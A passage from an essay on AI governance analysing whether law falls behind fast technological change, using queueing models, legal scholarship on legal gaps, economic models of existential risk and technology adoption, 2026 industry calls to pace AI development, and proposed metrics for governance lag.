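The third row uses the earlier example of a four-year rulemaking in which AI did the analysis and drafting ten times faster. Each hazard waits 17 months less, but about three times as many are waiting as in the first row. The agency can't reach the fourth row with AI alone, because the steps AI doesn't speed up take 29 months. Even with instant drafting, the number of uncovered hazards would rise if new hazards appeared more than about 1.7 times as often as before.

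This example assumes that the agency can work on any number of rules at once. If it finishes only three a year while ten hazards appear, and every hazard needs a new rule, its backlog grows by seven a year. If half of the hazards need one, the backlog grows by two a year, and if fewer than 30% do, the agency can keep up.

Waits can become long well before an agency reaches its limit. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, hazards appear at random, the agency handles them one at a time, and some take much longer than others. If the agency can finish three rules a year and 1.5 hazards a year need one, the average time from a hazard's appearance to a finished rule is eight months. If 2.7 hazards a year need a rule, the average rises to 40 months, because the backlog from a run of difficult cases takes years to clear. An agency near its limit also has the most to gain from AI. If AI doubled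 its capacity to six rules a year, the average would fall from 40 months to less than four.

Danger depends on expected harm, which neither the lag nor the number of hazards measures. If four unregulated solvents each kill ten people a year, adding sixteen that each kill one person a decade would multiply the number of unregulated hazards by five but raise deaths by only 4%. If the only addition were a virus with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people, expected deaths would be 26 times as high. Expected harm can also fall without a new law, for example if companies screen their orders voluntarily, or stay high after a law that nobody enforces.

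### Does older law already cover most new hazards?

Whether the gap widens therefore depends heavily on the share of hazards that need a new rule, which may be small. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, argues that older law usually applies to new technology without confusion. Traffic rules clearly cover cars with electric windows, for example. A Massachusetts court easily decided that a name typed at the end of an email could be a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams.

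When a new technology does cause legal problems, Bennett Moses sorts them into four types, all of which have appeared among the hazards and laws discussed so far:

1. People can do something that needs a rule of its own, such as making DNA with a machine on a laboratory bench.
2. Nobody is sure what the existing law means. Two British courts, for example, disagreed about whether the law on embryos covered cloned ones.
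3. A rule covers too much or too little. The US smallpox statute arguably made it a crime to synthesise a harmless virus used as a vaccine.
4. A rule rests on an assumption that is no longer true, as when a control works only because few people have the skill to get around it.

Only the first type clearly leaves a hazard without law. A court can often settle the second, and a small amendment may fix the others. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses adds that people often picture law and technology in a race, as if each had a measurable position on a track. She also doubts that lawmakers can avoid these problems by drafting "technology-neutral" statutes, and thinks courts, agencies and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules.

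Some laws become outdated for reasons that have little to do with technology. In *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, Salvador (2026) reviewed 62 works on obsolete rules, published between 1930 and 2024. About a third did not mention technology as a cause. The early writers mostly complained that legislatures passed statutes readily but seldom repealed them. Salvador distinguishes obsolescence, in which an existing rule stops working well because circumstances have changed, from a legal gap, in which no rule applies. A count of laws that lag behind technology will exaggerate how many hazards have no law if it includes both.

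These points greatly weaken the general claim that law falls behind technology. They weaken the claim about dangerous pathogens less, because general laws on homicide and negligence mostly apply after someone has released one. Bennett Moses gives examples rather than a count, so we can't tell from her work whether more or less than 30% of hazards need new rules. If AI mainly helps more people make substances that experts already know how to make, the share may be low, because many of those substances are already illegal or restricted.

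### Is the lag an excuse?

The University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* describes a widely accepted view that facts and inventions come first and law follows. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, rejects this view. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Law-Lag Narrative*, she argues in her 2016 book *The Ethics of Invention* that the view delegitimises governance. If people believe that law must always come late, they have little reason to demand that it come sooner.

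The guide also disputes the view that lawmakers have historically acted only after technologies were developed. Patent law shaped industrial invention, and environmental regulation restructured chemistry, while people were still developing these technologies. AI likewise grew up under laws on data, intellectual property and exports, and lawmakers seem to be merely catching up only if the history starts in 2022. In her essay *Governing innovation*, Jasanoff recalls asking a Harvard Law School seminar in 2009 whether they would ever say no to innovation. The class was silent, although the world was in a recession that she blamed partly on unregulated financial inventions.

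The evidence on rulemaking supports part of this criticism. US agencies finished dozens of major rules for the 2010 financial and health reforms within three years, while the silica dust rule took 19 years. Governments evidently have some choice about which rules wait. But workers breathed silica dust for those 19 years, however the delay is described, and the people who can block a law can still do so even if others believe lags are avoidable.

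Jasanoff's view also suggests that governments can reduce the number of new hazards by steering research, for instance by refusing to fund certain experiments. A focus on delay can miss this remedy. In Little's law, steering research lowers λ, the rate at which hazards appear, while faster rulemaking lowers W, the average time a hazard waits for a rule.

### Approvals and defences

Where a product needs approval before sale, slow deliberation delays the product rather than leaving people exposed to it. Suppose five new medicines a year each wait four years for approval. Twenty are then waiting, but no patient is taking an untested one outside a trial. Faster research would lengthen this queue without creating any hazard that lacks a rule.

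Terrorists and careless laboratories, like drug traffickers, won't wait for permission. A legislature could require a licence for the equipment or materials they need, but only if it knew what those were. Long queues for approval would also give patients good reason to ask for a weaker test.

AI can help defenders as well as people who create hazards. For example, the patch that helped DNA-screening software recognise disguised toxins reached suppliers without a new law. If defences improve fast enough, expected harm could fall even while more hazards lack rules. But a defence works only once people put it in place. Mythos Preview found software flaws faster than defenders could patch them, and a vaccine designed in a day still has to go through trials and reach people. Jones also argues that one broken link can be enough to cause harm, which is another reason not to assume that defence will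 keep pace.

### Risk per year and risk per step

Some technologies are dangerous for as long as people live with them. If many laboratories can make a deadly virus, one could escape in any year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this *state risk*. Other dangers come from developing something new, such as an experiment that might go disastrously wrong the first time anyone tries it. The paper calls this *transition risk*.

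Faster research reduces a risk that builds up each year until a defence exists, but not a risk that comes from a fixed number of experiments. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year until researchers invent a reliable defence. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If research goes five times as fast, it takes ten years and the risk is about 1%. Now suppose that the danger comes from 50 experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 5% whether scientists spread them over 50 years or ten.

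Running many experiments at once might also make each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ (zeta). If progress goes *m* times as fast, the risk per year becomes m^ζ times as large, but people face it for only 1/m as long, so the total changes by a factor of

m^ζ / m = m^(ζ − 1)

Speed makes no difference to the total when ζ is 1, but going twice as fast doubles it when ζ is 2. An exponent above 1 would be plausible if the same few inspectors had to oversee all the experiments, which is similar to the worry about lawmakers' limited attention.

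Both kinds of risk can be present at once. The table below assumes that a given amount of progress at today's speed carries a state risk of 5% and a transition risk of 1%, with ζ equal to 2.

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 2 times | 2.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 5 times | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 times | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |

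With these invented numbers, the world becomes safer if the speed doubles but more dangerous if it increases tenfold. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate may be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

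Stopping would avoid new transition risks but leave the existing state risk in place forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world kept repeating that century, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

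### Two models of policy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study *existential* catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In the main model of their 2024 paper, a planner decides how much consumption society should give up for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for systems that detect outbreaks. A poor society accepts more danger because it badly needs the extra consumption. A richer one values extra consumption less and has a better future to protect, so it spends more on safety.

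The yearly risk therefore rises and later falls, in what they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their illustration, technology grows by 2% a year, and the risk is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers to make the pattern clear. In the model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer.

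The planner in this model chooses the best policy and adjusts it at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with another example, in which safety improves on a fixed timetable. After *t* years, safety measures have divided the risk by (1 + t)², however fast technology advances. Technology multiplies the risk by (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster progress, so the yearly risk is proportional to

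(1 + t)^(k − 2)

If k is below 1, the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. With k at 0.5, that sum is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If k is 1.5, the yearly risk still falls every year, but so slowly that the sum is infinite and an eventual catastrophe is certain. This is the clearest case of the argument about research and law, because technology speeds up and safety doesn't.

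Real governments probably fall somewhere between the perfect planner and the fixed timetable. A rough way to model this is to add a delay to the planner's model, so that policy always suits the technology of four years earlier. With the numbers from the illustration, and counting only the period after the planner has begun to limit risk, raising growth from 2% to 20% a year would cut total state risk by about three-quarters, compared with nine-tenths without the delay. Above about 21% a year, faster growth would start to raise the total again. A constant lag therefore doesn't necessarily make acceleration dangerous, though this calculation leaves out transition risk and assumes that governments always adopt the right policy eventually.

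It is hard to defend the assumption that policy is a single choice by a world that maximises its own welfare. Carl Shulman raised this objection, quoted in a forum discussion, to an earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In practice, separate governments and veto players make these choices, and some of them bear little of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

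In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead examine how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology that already exists. In their model, the technology improves faster than the old one and can work in every sector, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so a disaster does more harm the later it comes.

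The planner learns about the risk by waiting. If the planner starts out believing there is a 10% chance of a hidden disaster that would take ten years to strike on average, 20 years without one should lower that estimate to about 1.5%. The planner adopts the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage. The best plan is to start with the sectors where misuse would do the least harm, and to speed up adoption only when a disaster has become unlikely.

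Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a future disaster worse, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. A government could correct this exactly with a different tax for each sector. If it can't tailor its policy that finely, it can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

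Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology should advance, while Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast people should use it, which is why the two papers appear to disagree about speed. A government could encourage research in general and still keep most laboratories from using a new method of making viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

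Both papers assume an unusually quick regulator. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner revises the rules continuously as evidence comes in, and only the evidence and the attempt to switch back are slow. If a legislature took four years to act, companies would decide how fast to adopt the technology in the meantime, and some of what they did could be impossible to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. If wider use revealed problems sooner, the case for adopting it early would be stronger, at least on a small scale.

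### Slowing the fast side

If lawmaking can't speed up enough, people could slow the technology. Halving the rate at which hazards appear would halve the number without a rule at any given time, even if each rule took as long to arrive as before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. Acemoglu and Lensman note that such proposals are made partly to gain time to find the dangers and write suitable rules.

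The idea gained support within the industry in 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

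Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down and said his company had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that the president also opposed a slowdown.

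Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more careful argument against a broad slowdown. A slowdown would postpone vaccines and other defences along with the hazards, and people would spend longer exposed to existing dangers. A narrower restriction, such as one on AI systems that design toxins, could avoid much of this harm. They accept that holding back tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may reduce risk more than changing the speed of research as a whole.

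If AI development slowed, researchers could still use today's models and would probably find better ways to use them, so research in chemistry and biology might keep speeding up for some time. Getting parties to agree to a slowdown would also be a problem, as it is with any other law or treaty. Companies can promise to limit their pace without a statute, but each will worry about a rival that doesn't, and a treaty would need the countries with the strongest AI industries to join.

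By December the calls had led to promises but no binding limit on the pace of AI development in the United States. The White House accord was voluntary, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Most statutes take longer than this to pass, so it is too early to judge whether a law will follow.

### How to measure the lag

Researchers would need regular measurements to tell whether the gap is widening. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) proposes some for robots that use AI, and divides the delay into parts. *Observational lag* is the time before officials can reliably see how people use the robots and what effects the robots have. *Institutional lag* runs from a confirmed warning to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* runs from measurable losses in pay or work until help reaches the people affected.

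Under Liu's definition, a formal review or a funded programme ends the lag, even if it creates no enforceable duty, but public statements and early consultations don't. This test is looser than requiring a binding rule to be in force, so researchers would have to choose one definition and keep to it. On Liu's test, the lag for a solvent might end when an agency opened a formal review, years before any limit applied.

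Splitting the delay would make it easier to choose a remedy. If ten years pass before anyone notices that a solvent causes cancer and two more before a ban, faster lawmaking can shorten the delay by at most two years. Liu also recommends recording how many cases officials can see, because an agency may respond quickly to the few it knows about and miss the rest. A government could commit in advance to starting a review when a set threshold is crossed. Liu's example, with purely illustrative figures, is a warehouse where robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%.

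Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests measuring *accountability elasticity*, which is how much an institution's ability to investigate, intervene and correct mistakes grows when its activity grows. If orders for synthetic DNA rose tenfold while the number of trained reviewers doubled, the elasticity would be about 0.3 (log 2 / log 10). A value of 1 would mean that oversight had grown as fast as orders. But counting reviewers can overstate oversight, because a person can be formally responsible for a decision without having time to examine it. Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through one automated system.

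A yearly survey of new hazards could combine these ideas with the three meanings of the gap:

| What to measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lag for each hazard | Dates of its first appearance, first confirmed warning and first binding rule | Leaving out hazards that still have no rule makes lawmakers look faster |
| Number without a rule | All known hazards that no binding rule covers | A longer list may only mean that people searched harder |
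| Expected harm | Deaths and illnesses, plus estimates for disasters that haven't happened | The worst hazards may leave no record until it is too late |

For some familiar hazards, the harm from delay is fairly easy to estimate. The US workplace safety agency estimated how many lives its silica rule would save each year, which gives a rough estimate of the lives lost for each year the rule was late. For an engineered virus, researchers would have to rely on expert forecasts, and those could differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

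AI will also change the measured gap between hazards and law. If it lets toxicologists test thousands of old chemicals in a year, they may find many previously unknown dangers. The recorded number of hazards without a rule would then rise sharply, as would the average lag if researchers counted from each chemical's first use, even though people had been exposed to the same chemicals all along.
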